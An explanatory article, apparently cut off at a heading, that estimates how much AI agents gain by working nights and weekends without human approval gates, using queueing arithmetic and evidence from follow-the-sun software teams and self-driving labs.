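# What AI agents gain by working nights and weekends without human approval

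## Working-hours approval and the hours it leaves idle

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, changing files or sending messages to other agents, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses roughly this definition. Agents now write software, run computer experiments and process credit applications. Many are gated, which means they must stop at certain points, called gates, until a person approves an action, answers a question or reviews a result. An unattended agent keeps working with nobody watching or approving.

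How long an agent waits at a gate depends partly on when it gets there. Under working-hours gating, only a team on duty can open the gates. A team that works from 9 to 5, Monday to Friday, covers 40 of the week's 168 hours. The other 128 hours fall into five off-hours gaps: four weeknights of 16 hours each and a weekend of 64 hours, from Friday 17:00 to Monday 9:00. An agent that reaches a gate at 17:30 on a Friday sits idle for 63.5 hours, even if the reviewer then needs only ten seconds to decide.

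### Kinds of gate

Approving each action is the strictest common form of human approval. In Manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the product's documentation. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has since changed the default to auto mode, in which a second model checks actions instead of the user. The change applied to new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and later versions of the software extended it to every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

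When a script starts Claude Code in the background, the program by default denies any tool call that needs approval, unless someone has approved that kind of call in advance. The agent then has to find another way or give up rather than wait until morning, so a team that wants work done overnight has to set permissions before leaving.

A checkpoint during a task is a looser gate. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines it as a point where execution pauses for human permission, clarification or other input. A developer can place the checkpoint in advance, or the agent can request it. Claude Code's plan mode has a checkpoint placed in advance. The agent studies the code and writes a plan, and it normally edits nothing until a person accepts the plan. People look harder at plans than at single commands. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission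 prompts.

GitHub, where many software teams keep their code, by default requires a person to click a button before automated workflows, including tests, run on a change submitted by its Copilot agent. This is a security measure, because the workflows may have access to secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) says the rule "slows down the feedback loop", and administrators can now switch it off. If the rule is on and nobody is working overnight, an agent that submits a change at 18:00 has to wait until morning for the test results.

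Agents also stop for reasons other than permission. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by missing test results or diagnostic information (21%), vague requests (13%), missing credentials (12%) and needing approval before an action (11%). Even if a team switches off every permission prompt, its agent may therefore still stop after working hours because it lacks a password.

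The third common gate is review of the finished result. In software, this usually happens through a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that someone submits for review before it is merged. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* states that Copilot's agent works on a separate branch and leaves the decision to merge to a person. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* adds that if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count towards the required number, so a second person has to review it. The agent can begin another task while the earlier result waits, so it loses running hours only when the next task builds on a result that nobody has accepted yet. Review capacity, the amount of work that the available people can check in a week, still limits output.

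### Throughput, calendar time and the 4.2 ceiling

Extra hours can improve both throughput and calendar time. Throughput is the amount of work finished and accepted per week. Calendar time is the time from the start of a piece of work to its end, including nights and weekends. A team that doubles its agents may double its throughput while each task takes as long as before. A company with a backlog of five hundred small bugs cares about throughput, while someone who needs one particular result before deciding what to do next cares about calendar time.

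The same ratio bounds the gain in running hours for both. An agent that can run only while reviewers are on duty gets 40 hours a week, and an agent that never has to stop gets 168:

168 / 40 = 4.2

If the agent's speed and the number of agents stay fixed, working nights and weekends can multiply running hours by at most 4.2. Reaching that limit takes a rather extreme comparison, in which the agent that needs approval stops at exactly 17:00 every day, while the unattended agent always has useful work, never goes off course overnight, and produces only what reviewers have time to check.

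In practice, contrary to the assumption, the gated agent keeps working after 17:00 until it reaches its next gate. How far into the night it gets depends on its run length between gates, which is how long it can usefully work before it next needs a person.

### Forty hours of serial work

A hypothetical job needs 40 hours of running time, and each step needs the result of the one before, so adding workers does not shorten it. One agent starts the job on Monday at 9:00. Reviewers instantly answer any request that arrives from 9:00 to 17:00, including one that arrives at exactly 17:00.

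Without approval stops, an agent that starts a 40-hour job at 9:00 on Monday finishes at 1:00 on Wednesday. If it needs approval every 16 running hours, it stops at 1:00 on Tuesday and again at 1:00 on Wednesday, waits eight hours each time, and finishes at 17:00 on Wednesday, 56 hours after the start. If it needs approval every running hour, it gets its last approval of the day at 17:00, works until 18:00, and then waits 15 hours. It therefore runs nine hours a day and finishes at 13:00 on Friday, 100 hours after the start.

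The table adds an approval gate every 24 running hours, a Friday start, and the number of hours an agent runs per week if it always has more work to do.

| Rule | Calendar time, Monday start | Calendar time, Friday start | Running hours per week | Gain in running hours from going unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended | 40 hours | 40 hours | 168 | – |
| Gate every 24 running hours | 40 hours | 88 hours | 120 | 1.4 times |
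| Gate every 16 running hours | 56 hours | 104 hours | 80 | 2.1 times |
| Gate every running hour | 100 hours | 148 hours | 45 | 3.7 times |

Even hourly gates leave the gain short of 4.2, because each day's last approval buys one more hour of work. A single overnight run of 16 hours already halves the ceiling. The starting day matters about as much as the spacing of the gates: a Friday start adds 48 hours to the jobs with hourly and 16-hour gates, and nothing to the unattended one. (The unattended job ends early on Sunday, though, and a user who reads no results before Monday morning gains less than the table suggests.)

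A job can finish sooner with more frequent gates. A gate every 12 running hours stops the agent at 21:00 each evening and stretches the job to 76 hours. With a gate every 8 running hours, the job takes only 56, since every other gate falls at 17:00, just before people leave. But if each run takes a minute longer than planned, the agent misses the reviewer every afternoon and the job takes about 104 hours. A team can take advantage of this timing by scheduling its checkpoint for mid-afternoon, early enough to allow for overruns, and giving the agent a long stretch of work for the night.

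Reported run times between gates range from seconds to days. Anthropic found that the median turn in interactive Claude Code sessions lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile was a little over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Nearly all of those turns would belong in the table's bottom row or below it. But the data are almost a year old and come from sessions with a user at hand, many of them on small requests. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite much longer runs, including a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Code workflows that lasted several days.

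METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human nearly five hours. As Anthropic points out, this figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs. An agent that finishes five hours of human work in twenty minutes needs approval again after twenty minutes. Under the same approval rules, faster agents may therefore spend more of the week idle, unless people also give them larger tasks.

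Instant answers are an idealisation. Reviewers also take time to respond during the day, and that delay adds to the time lost overnight.

### The mean wait for a request at a random moment

Many requests do not come from a job that someone started at 9:00 on a Monday. A customer applies for credit at midnight, or an experiment of unpredictable length ends on a Saturday. For a request that arrives at a random moment of the week, the mean wait follows from two facts about each off-hours gap. The chance of landing in a gap of *g* hours is *g*/168. A request that lands there finds, on average, half the gap still to run, which is *g*/2 hours. Each gap thus contributes *g*²/2 divided by 168, and requests in working hours contribute nothing:

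mean wait = (4 × 16²/2 + 64²/2) / 168 = (512 + 2,048) / 168 ≈ 15.2 hours

The weekend accounts for 2,048 of the 2,560 in the numerator, or 80% of the waiting, although it covers only 38% of the week. It is four times as long as a weeknight, and it contributes sixteen times as much because waiting grows with the square of a period's length.

This is an example of the waiting-time paradox. *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (Masuda and Hiraoka, 2020) shows that the mean wait equals the mean of the squared intervals divided by twice the mean interval. A random moment tends to fall in a long interval because long intervals take up more time. *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (Masuda and Porter, 2020) illustrates this with a bus stop where each hour has six intervals of 4 minutes and three of 12. The long intervals cover 36 of the 60 minutes, so a passenger arrives during one 60% of the time. The mean wait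 is 4 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 20 seconds for half the average interval. The effect is stronger with reviewers. Half the average off-hours gap is 12.8 hours, but a request that arrives outside working hours waits 20 hours on average.

Because the mean wait depends on the squares of the gap lengths, a brief review during the longest gap, the weekend, reduces it most. If one person checks in at 9:00 on Sunday and clears whatever is waiting, the weekend splits into gaps of 40 and 24 hours, and the mean wait drops from 15.2 hours to 9.5. Eliminating the gaps is far more expensive, since keeping one reviewer on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 full-time people.

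The formula holds only if requests arrive at times that do not depend on the clock, which is not the case for a gated agent on a steady job. With hourly gates, the agent makes 45 requests a week, 40 of which get an instant answer, and the mean wait is about 2.7 hours. Yet it is idle for 123 of the week's 168 hours. An organisation that tracked the average time to approval would see a fairly low figure and miss most of the idle time.

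### What people can review

Reviewers can check only a limited amount of work while on duty, a limit the discussion so far has ignored. The amount of work accepted each week is therefore the smaller of what the agents produce and what people can review.

Suppose an agent makes one change every two hours and reviewers can check 50 changes a week. The agent makes 20 changes a week if it runs only in working hours and 84 if it runs around the clock, of which people accept at most 50. Working nights and weekends therefore multiplies throughput by 2.5, but it also leaves 34 changes unreviewed each week. After four weeks the backlog is 136 changes, which would take nearly three weeks to review. Three such agents would make 60 changes in working hours alone, more than the reviewers can check, so running them at night would only add to the backlog.

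When daytime output is below review capacity, the gain from working nights is a factor of 4.2 or the ratio of review capacity to daytime output, whichever is smaller. When daytime output already meets review capacity, there is no gain. A team can tell which case applies by comparing its daytime output with its review capacity, and it probably has both numbers.

Delays grow even before reviewers reach that limit, however. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models an organisation as a queue in which tasks compete for scarce human attention. If ρ is the share of reviewing capacity in use, the mean time a task waits before anyone starts on it is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), and it grows without bound once work arrives as fast as people can clear it. At 20 changes a week against a capacity of 50, ρ is 0.4 and the factor is 0.67. At 45 changes, ρ is 0.9 and the factor is 9. Throughput has a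 little more than doubled, while the wait has grown more than thirteenfold. The formula assumes that tasks arrive at random, but changes made overnight reach reviewers all at once, which makes the wait longer. An agent that makes a change every two hours leaves 32 of them over a weekend, and reviewers who clear ten a day are still working through them on Thursday.

The model also includes rework, the repair of errors that review missed. In the example, 50 reviews in 40 hours come to 0.8 hours each. If one change in ten later takes the same people four hours to repair, the average change takes 1.2 hours of their time and weekly capacity falls from 50 to 33. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that as the queue lengthens, it becomes rational for reviewers to let more low- and medium-risk output through unread, because checking any one item delays all the others.

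*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, the company had come close to that target. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Additional working days explain at most a fifth of the extra output, so the study is evidence about what happens when output exceeds reviewers' capacity for any reason, rather than about added working time specifically. Quality did not visibly suffer by the study's two measures of harm, reverted changes and fixes after merging.

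Review capacity depends partly on how closely reviewers choose to look. The company could have held scrutiny constant and accepted fewer changes. Tools now make it easier to reduce human scrutiny instead. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a repository can count an AI reviewer's approval towards the number it requires. The setting is off by default, and a new commit cancels the approval. Where one approval is enough, turning the setting on can remove both the need for a person's final approval and the limit of 50.

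### More agents by day instead of one by night

An organisation can also get more agent-hours by running more agents during office hours instead of running them at night. One agent running around the clock works 168 hours a week, so matching it takes 4.2 agents working 40 hours each, or 21 agents for every 5. If the work divides into independent pieces and the organisation can rent enough computing, the daytime agents get just as much done, and people are there to answer their questions.

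Whether the work divides is the crux. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, says that if a share *p* of a job splits perfectly among *s* workers and the rest must happen in sequence, the speedup is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With 4.2 workers, the speedup is 4.2 if the whole job can be split among them, 3.2 if nine-tenths of it can, and 1.6 if half can. If 4.2 agents that work strictly from 9 to 5 start the 40-hour job on Monday at 9:00 a.m., they finish on Tuesday at about 10:30 a.m. if all of it can be split, and on Thursday morning, 73 hours after the start, if half can. The single unattended agent finishes on Wednesday at 1:00 a.m., so the daytime team finishes first if at least about 79% of the job can be split.

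Real teams of agents do worse than the formula. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* is an experiment on exactly this question.

In this 2026 paper, the experimenters created highly parallel, mixed and sequential tasks for teams of language models by fixing in advance which subtasks depended on which others. The highly parallel tasks gained most from additional agents, but even their speedup stayed significantly below Amdahl's bound, so the 79% is a minimum.

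*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same law to people. In its model, agents do the routine part of a task, but human judgement on whatever is new cannot be divided among them. If a tenth of a project consists of such judgement, no number of agents can speed the project up more than tenfold. The paper acknowledges that its simulations illustrate the model rather than test it. Still, the limit it describes applies to agents working by day or unattended at night. More agent-hours of either kind get more routine work done in a week, but they don't shorten the human part of a novel project.

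Extra hours matter most where adding workers cannot replace them, as in serial work or work that depends on scarce machines. If the agent controls a single laboratory robot or a fixed set of chips, 4.2 daytime agents would need 4.2 times the equipment, whereas an agent working at night uses equipment that would otherwise sit idle.

### When only some items need a person

Many systems send only the doubtful cases to a person. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that carry out identity checks for a consumer credit product. About four in five cases finished the same day without a reviewer, and the rest went to people and finished within a week. Before the agents were introduced, the median case took roughly two to three days.

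For the average time to a decision they give a simple model. If a share *p* of cases passes straight through in time *L*, and the rest wait an additional time *W* for a person, then

mean time = *L* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

Guda and colleagues present the model symbolically, without observed values, and leave fitting it to data for later. If *W* is the 15.2-hour mean wait from above and a fifth of cases go to people, working-hours gating adds about three hours to the average. Hardly any applicant experiences that three-hour delay, because four in five don't wait for a person at all and the rest wait 15.2 hours on average, or most of a weekend if they apply on a Friday evening. Sending fewer cases to people reduces the number of applicants who wait, but doesn't shorten the wait for those who still do.

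Reviewers must still be able to keep up with the changes referred to them. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), the queue is stable when the arrival rate of cases times the share that needs a person is below the number of reviewers times the rate at which each one works. In the earlier example, reviewers who can check 50 changes a week can support 250 if they see only one in five. Three agents make 60 changes a week in working hours and 252 around the clock. Working nights and weekends therefore increases completed changes by almost the full factor of 4.2, whereas it added nothing when people reviewed every change. The 252 changes slightly exceed the reviewers' limit, and the paper's remedy is to let the system tolerate a higher error rate so that it refers fewer cases.

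Selective review helps much less with serial work. Suppose each step in a chain takes an hour and has a one-in-five chance of needing a person before the next can begin. The agent will complete ten steps without stopping only about 11% of the time. If it starts at 17:00, it will stop to wait for a person at about 22:00 on average.

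## Follow-the-sun software teams in different time zones

Software companies tried to use the night long before they had AI agents. In follow-the-sun development, a team ends its day by handing unfinished work to a team many time zones away, where the day is just starting, so that the project finishes sooner. Each site needs the previous site's output before it can continue. The extra shifts fill the same weeknight hours when an agent waiting for human approval sits idle. Companies and universities have tested the idea since the 1990s, and their results give some indication of how much sooner projects finish when they get extra working hours.

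Follow-the-sun and round-the-clock coverage have different purposes, according to Kroll, Richardson and colleagues in *Empirical Evidence in Follow the Sun Software Development* (2018). Round-the-clock sites run different operations on different shifts so that somebody is always on duty. A support desk that works this way can answer a caller at 3 a.m., but no project ends earlier because of it. In software, round-the-clock teams do not pass their tasks on, according to Kroll, Estácio and colleagues in *An Initial Framework for Researching Follow-the-Sun Software Development* (2014). That arrangement suits any phase of a project, whereas they recommend follow-the-sun only for development and testing.

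Erran Carmel, an information-systems scholar at American University, has written much of the theory. Carmel sets four conditions for a follow-the-sun project: at least two sites in different time zones, high dependency between the sites, the aim of shortening the project, and an actual reduction in its duration. The fourth condition is awkward because it makes success part of the definition. It excludes projects that try daily handoffs and finish late, and any test of whether the method works has to count those projects.

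### The theoretical saving and the cost of a handoff

In theory, two sites cut a project's duration by 50% and three sites by 67%. The reasoning is short. If *n* sites each work a full eight-hour day in turn, the project gets *n* times as many working hours per day and takes 1/*n* of the time:

saving = 1 − 1/*n*

Three sites cover all 24 hours from Monday to Friday, or 120 hours a week, which is three times the 40 hours of a single team. An unattended agent also works weekends, so it can work at most 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times as many as a single team.

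This arithmetic treats a handoff as free. Suppose instead that each site loses *h* hours of its eight-hour shift to reading what arrived, guessing at what the last team meant, repairing misunderstandings and writing notes for the next team. The project then gets *n*(8 − *h*) useful hours a day, compared with 8 at a single site that has no handoffs:

saving = 1 − 8 / (*n*(8 − *h*))

| Hours lost per shift | Duration with two sites | Duration with three sites |
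|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% shorter | 67% shorter |
| 1 | 43% shorter | 62% shorter |
| 2 | 33% shorter | 56% shorter |
| 4 | no change | 33% shorter |
| 5 | 33% longer | 11% shorter |

Losing an hour of each shift to handoffs slows the work only a little. But if handoffs take up half of each shift, two sites get no more done than one. With three sites, the advantage disappears when handoffs take up two-thirds of each shift.

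A loss of that size is plausible. *Researching into Follow-the-Sun Software Development* (Kroll, Hess and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulation by Setamanit, Wakeland and Raffo that compared a single-site project with two follow-the-sun versions. With two sites and no overlap in working hours, the project took 50% longer than at a single site, which Setamanit and colleagues attributed to communication problems at the handoffs. With three sites and some overlap, it took 11% less time than at a single site. If every site has a full-sized team, both results correspond to a loss of five hours or slightly more per shift. That figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it is an informed guess about handoff loss rather than a measurement.

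The 50% and 67% figures also depend on having more people. Two fully staffed sites use twice as many hours of labour per day as one, and three use three times as many. Seshasai, Malter and Gupta (2007), in *The Use of Information Systems in Collocated and Distributed Teams*, conclude that a three-shift team would have to finish at least three times as fast as a single-site team to prove itself superior. By that standard, a three-shift team with flawless handoffs would only match a single-site team. That may not matter to a company in a hurry, and the 2014 paper by Kroll and colleagues treats follow-the-sun as a method for clients who need a product quickly and for whom cost is irrelevant.

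A company that spreads its existing staff over several sites gains no working hours. Carmel, Espinosa and Dubinsky (2010), in *"Follow the Sun" Workflow in Global Software Development*, give a condition that fits this case best: a project gets shorter only if savings in coordination time within each site and higher personal productivity together outweigh the added coordination between sites. Smaller groups hold fewer meetings, and people who have the code to themselves for eight hours may get more done. These benefits are real, but they come nowhere near doubling the pace of work.

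Carmel and Espinosa also wrote a book on working across time zones. The reviewer in CM Crossroads' *Book Review* praises its chapters on strategy but has never seen follow-the-sun happen. The reviewer's reason is that a handoff needs a conversation in which one person would have to tell another everything in their head.

### Company trials

The first documented attempt at follow-the-sun development was in 1997, when IBM set up five teams in five countries. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported an IBM plan that fits this description. Programmers in China, Belarus, India and Latvia were to write small Java modules and send their code at the end of each working day to an IBM centre in the United States, where one team would continue the work of all four groups. IBM's managers found the daily handoffs too hard to coordinate, so they dropped them and ran the five sites as an ordinary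 distributed project.

IBM tried again, and Treinen and Miller-Frost described the results in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 2006. In one project, the company merged a group in the United States with one in Australia into a single team. Kroll and colleagues called this project highly successful in their 2011 review but did not quantify the time saved. Three other projects, split between the United States and India, failed, and IBM abandoned them.

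The American designers had never worked with the Indian team, and they wrote specifications full of assumptions that the Indian developers could easily misread. When the code came back wrong and time was short, the Americans often redid it themselves, regardless of the budget. Poor cost estimates and differences between the two sites' development environments also contributed to the failure. According to the review, these three projects attempted "true" follow-the-sun, with several developers working on the same code, so it is unclear whether the successful American and Australian team passed on unfinished work as often.

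Teams in Britain, the United States and Singapore kept up daily handovers on a shared codebase during a year-long project that Yap described in 2005. They used extreme programming, a method built on short cycles and collective ownership of code, so nobody had to ask permission to continue a colleague's work. But the sites misunderstood one another when someone needed help. People at one site tended not to ask for it, people at another did not offer it unless asked, and people at the third thought that describing a problem amounted to asking. Yap's account is an experience report and does not compare the project with a single-site one.

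By 2005, the Indian software company Infosys was using follow-the-sun selectively, for stretches of a project lasting from a day to several months. The company considered the method limited and highly dependent on the task and the phase of development. Kroll, Prikladnicki and colleagues (2013) later ran a small trial at Infosys, in which five professionals in India, Mexico and Australia built an internal application over about four weeks. The researchers concluded that follow-the-sun was feasible. The trial had no single-site team building the same application for comparison, so it is evidence that daily handoffs can work for a month but provides little evidence about speed. Kroll and colleagues also note that companies have tried the method and dropped it because it was too hard to implement.

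### Experiments with fictional maps

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of time separation from those of language and culture, but the tasks they use are very simple. Espinosa, Nan and Carmel ran the best known experiment in 2007, with 42 pairs. Their paper *Temporal Distance, Communication Patterns, and Task Performance in Teams* (2015) gives the full procedure and extends the experiment to 132 pairs and harder versions of the task.

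In each pair, the map designer had thirteen pictures on paper, the first for practice. Each picture had a background, two icons and a path of five arrows. The map maker had to rebuild the pictures on a computer from a stock of eight backgrounds and twelve icons, some of which looked nearly alike. The two could communicate only by typed messages. The experimenters compressed a working week into four 15-minute "workdays" and varied whether the partners shared all, two-thirds, one-third or none of each workday. With no overlap, one person worked a whole day alone and left just as the other arrived.

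*Communication and Performance across Time Zones* (Nan, Espinosa and Carmel, 2009) reports a U-shaped curve for speed. Pairs worked fastest with full overlap in their working hours, slowed down with a small separation, and sped up again as the separation grew to no overlap. But accuracy fell as separation grew.

The later paper partly explains both results. Messages that only passed on information were associated with faster work, while exchanges in which the partners settled what the information meant were associated with more accurate work. Most of the direct effect of time separation disappeared once the analysis controlled for how often the partners wrote and how often they took turns. A designer who will be gone when the map maker arrives has good reason to write everything down at once. The map maker can then work without interruption, but has nobody to ask if an instruction is ambiguous.

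The experiment is weak evidence that extra shifts save time. One of the two fast conditions was full overlap, which is how people in one office work. Each partner also had a fixed role, so nobody had to take over a half-finished task and work out what the previous person was trying to do, which is the hard part of a software handoff.

Van Solingen and Valkema used the same kind of map in 2010 to test the effect of the number of sites. Their students worked through 21 maps over three days, in daily cycles of two, three, or four or more simulated sites. Overall working speed rose with the number of sites. Some increase was expected because each extra site adds a shift to the day. The 67% saving would require speed to rise in proportion to the number of sites.

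Two smaller experiments compared ways of working within follow-the-sun. In one, twelve students copied maps in five shifts of 15 minutes. Groups that could adapt their plan were faster than groups that followed a prescribed one, but not always more accurate. In the other, Hess and Audy had eight students and professionals build parts of a mathematical program in two shifts of 20 minutes. A set handoff procedure, which included writing automated tests first, led to fewer difficulties than improvising. Handoff loss therefore depends partly on how teams work, though 20-minute shifts leave little to hand over.

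### The 10% result

The time-saving figure that reviews quote most often comes from *Follow the Sun Software Development* (Carmel, Dubinsky and Espinosa, 2009). The paper describes a quasi-experiment (a comparison without random assignment) in which 15 students worked on real software for 14 weeks. They simulated the part of the Unix operating system that decides which program runs next. One team worked follow-the-sun, while a control team worked in the ordinary way.

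Later accounts disagree about what changed by 10%. The 2011 review by Kroll and colleagues reports a "time gain" of 10% and adds that the experimenters thought the gain could be larger. The 2014 framework paper by Kroll and colleagues contradicts itself, stating that the follow-the-sun teams were faster and then that development time "increased by 10%". The original paper's abstract describes a measurement of the speed of software work but gives no percentage. The follow-the-sun team was probably about 10% faster, or took about 10% less time, and the "increase" in time is probably a slip. The difference between these two readings is small, because a team that works 10% faster needs 9% less time.

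The speed measure is a more serious problem. The experimenters counted check-ins (each time a developer saves changes to the shared code) and revisions per file in a given period. A follow-the-sun team has to check in its work at the end of every shift so that the next shift can get it. Carmel and colleagues define a handoff as the check-in of work on which the next site depends. The count could therefore go up without the software being finished any earlier. Even if the 10% figure is accurate, it is a fifth of the theoretical saving for two sites.

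### The 24-hour knowledge factory

A longer comparison with professionals took place at IBM in 2004. Gupta and Seshasai had proposed a "24-hour knowledge factory", which extends follow-the-sun to any kind of knowledge work. They thought it suited work done in stages, where each stage uses the output of the one before and there are natural breaks for handing over. With Malter, they then tested the idea on two teams of seven developers over twelve months. The teams wrote two parts of the same software package, under the same management and deadlines. One team worked at a single American site, while the other was split between the United States and India and passed work back and forth.

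The teams performed about equally well. The distributed team took roughly 6% less time to resolve a software problem report and logged 76 actions on these reports per week, compared with 70 for the single-site team. There was only one team of each kind, so differences this small mean little. Seshasai and colleagues read the result as proof that distance need not hurt performance, and add that the distributed team cost less because wages in India were lower.

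The two teams reached this result in different ways. In the distributed team, 81% of meeting items concerned short-term matters, compared with 39% for the team in one building. As the deadline for adding new features approached, the distributed team made 84 changes to the source code, compared with 14 for the other team. Its developers also documented their decisions better, because they could not settle things informally in person.

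Developers on the distributed team seem mostly to have kept to their own code rather than continuing the other shift's work. If the two shifts had regularly continued each other's work, most pieces of code would have had at least two authors, but the team averaged 1.1 developers per piece, compared with 1.6 for the single-site team. The distributed team did share problem reports, with about three people updating each. So although the experiment tested a distributed team well, it was a poor test of daily handoffs.

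Seshasai and colleagues acknowledge that the study also did not test finishing time. They gave both teams the same number of people and the same delivery date, so the study could not show whether either team would have finished sooner.

### Delay in ordinary distributed projects

*An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) uses much more data, which at first seem to settle the matter against follow-the-sun. It examined every change to the software of two departments of Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, from July 1997 to July 1999. Department A had sites in Britain, Germany and India, and Department B had sites in the United States and Ireland. Each unit of work was a modification request for a new feature or a repair.

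In Department A, a request took about 5 days from the first code change to the last when everyone involved was at one site, and 12.7 days when people at two or more sites took part. In Department B, the figures were 7 and 18 days. Work across sites took about 2.5 times as long in both departments. The data covered 2,227 requests in one department and 4,974 in the other.

Yet the 2.5 figure describes work that happened to involve people in different places, and none of that work was follow-the-sun. A request counted as distributed if anyone who opened it or changed code for it was at another site. One person owned each request and brought in colleagues as needed, and no team passed its unfinished work to the next time zone at the end of the day to save time. Because Britain and Germany are an hour apart, much of the delay in Department A may have had nothing to do with the time difference.

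Distance itself may not cause the delay. When Herbsleb and Mockus controlled for the number of people involved, the size of the change, how many parts of the system it touched and a few other factors, working across sites no longer had a significant effect on how long a request took. Distributed requests took longer mainly because they involved more people. The researchers found the same result in Department B, which they had held back until they finished analyzing Department A.

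A survey in Department A suggests why more people became involved. Respondents dealt with 16 people a week at their own site and about 5 elsewhere, and they found it harder to work out whom to contact at other sites. They waited for information, a discussion or a decision about twice a month, whether the other person was local or remote. The wait averaged 0.9 days when the person was local and 2.4 days when they were remote.

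### How much evidence there is

For their 2018 survey, Kroll and colleagues searched seven digital libraries for research on follow-the-sun published since 1990. Of 2,406 results they kept 57 papers, which reported 32 separate studies. About a third of the papers described someone's experience, and about a quarter proposed a solution. Only five evaluated a technique that someone had put into practice. No more than eight papers came out in any year, and researchers did not agree on a definition. Kroll and colleagues found no sign that the method was becoming more popular in industry.

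This evidence is a thin basis for any estimate of the saving. The controlled experiments mostly used students and invented tasks, and most of the company trials had no comparison. No experiment described above timed professionals building the same product with and without daily handoffs. Follow-the-sun may still work, since the American and Australian team at IBM apparently succeeded with it. But none of these trials showed the full saving of 50% or 67%, and the companies that gave the method up blamed the handoffs and the resulting misunderstandings rather than a shortage of hours.

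### An agent without a shift change

An agent that keeps running after 17:00 doesn't have to hand its work to anyone. It still has its files and a record of the approaches it has tried, so it avoids the handoff problems that made most human attempts fail. This advantage lasts only while the agent keeps that record. If it has to restart from a summary of its earlier work, details can be lost, much as they are when one developer hands work to another.

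An unattended agent would lose much less time to handoffs than a follow-the-sun team. A three-site team goes through 15 handoffs a week. If each one takes up five hours of an eight-hour shift, which is roughly what the simulation implied, the team gets 45 useful hours out of 120, barely more than the 40 of a single site. An agent that runs all week and has people take over its results once each working morning goes through only five handoffs. Even if it sat idle for five hours each time, it would keep 143 of its 168 hours, a loss of about 15%.

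Agents need fewer handoffs than follow-the-sun teams. A team hands off work after each eight-hour shift, whereas an agent can work for 64 hours over a weekend before anyone needs to look at the result. But a misunderstanding that a colleague in the next time zone would have noticed after eight hours can affect everything the agent does until Monday.

People in the failed projects between the United States and India also wrote instructions, went home and left someone else to interpret them. The developers in India could at least send a question and get an answer the next day, but the projects failed anyway. An agent that receives a vague specification on Friday evening is in much the same position. Anthropic found that agents stop most often to offer a choice between approaches, which suggests that such gaps in the instructions are common. An agent's users can redo the work themselves, as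 the American developers did, but then they lose the time that the night was supposed to save.

The map experiment resembles this situation even more closely than the software projects do, because a designer writes instructions and leaves, and a map maker carries them out alone. The loss of accuracy without overlap probably applies to agents too, since it comes from having no chance to discuss what the instructions mean, and an absent user cannot discuss them with an agent either. The U-shaped curve for speed is less likely to apply. People lose time when they switch between work and chat, while an agent can answer a message in seconds and resume its work.

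In the morning, a person has to take over the agent's work, much as a team takes over from colleagues in another time zone. That person did not do the work but must understand it well enough to accept it, correct it or build on it. IBM's distributed team shows that a written record of decisions can help, and an agent can easily produce one. People still need time to read it, and the length of the morning review determines how much of the night's progress a team can use.

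The Lucent data apply to the time an agent spends waiting for people, so there is no reason to expect a task to take 2.5 times as long just because an agent works on it at night. But a task that needs a password from one person, a decision from another and a review from a third involves more people, and at Lucent the number of people involved was closely tied to how long a request took. A team can benefit more from unattended nights by settling as many of these matters as possible before it leaves, or by giving one person the authority to settle them all.

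Other findings do not carry over to AI agents. Time-zone teams lost effort to differences in language and in customs about asking for help, and to a weaker sense of belonging to one team. Carmel, Espinosa and Dubinsky set the condition that savings within each site must outweigh the added coordination between sites. That condition applies to people spread over several sites. An agent that works at night adds hours without splitting up a team, and the company pays for computing rather than for a second or third payroll.

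A developer in Bangalore who takes over a project from Boston has one advantage over an AI agent working the same hours. The developer can choose between two designs, approve a risky change or call the person who has the password. The agent may work faster, but it still needs someone who is awake when a step requires a person's decision, approval or access.

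## Laboratories that run experiments without staff

A laboratory is harder to leave running overnight than a computer, because somebody has to weigh out ingredients, carry samples between instruments and decide what to try next. A self-driving laboratory gives these jobs to machines. Running it through nights and weekends could in principle help a lot, because most of its work has to be done in sequence and its instruments are expensive.

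*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a basic cycle in which software represents the laboratory's current knowledge, often as a statistical model, and selects the next experiment or batch of experiments. Robots carry out the work, instruments measure the results, and the software updates the model before the cycle repeats. A common selection method is Bayesian optimisation, which favours experiments whose predicted results are good or highly uncertain.

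A laboratory that runs without staff can outdo a chemist by working more hours a day, completing more experiments per hour, or choosing better experiments. Only the extra hours depend on running unattended at night, because a chemist with the same robots and software would have the other two advantages from 9 to 5. Readers can therefore learn little about the value of running at night from a claim that a laboratory is "100 times faster" unless someone separates the effects of the three.

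### Liverpool's mobile robot chemist

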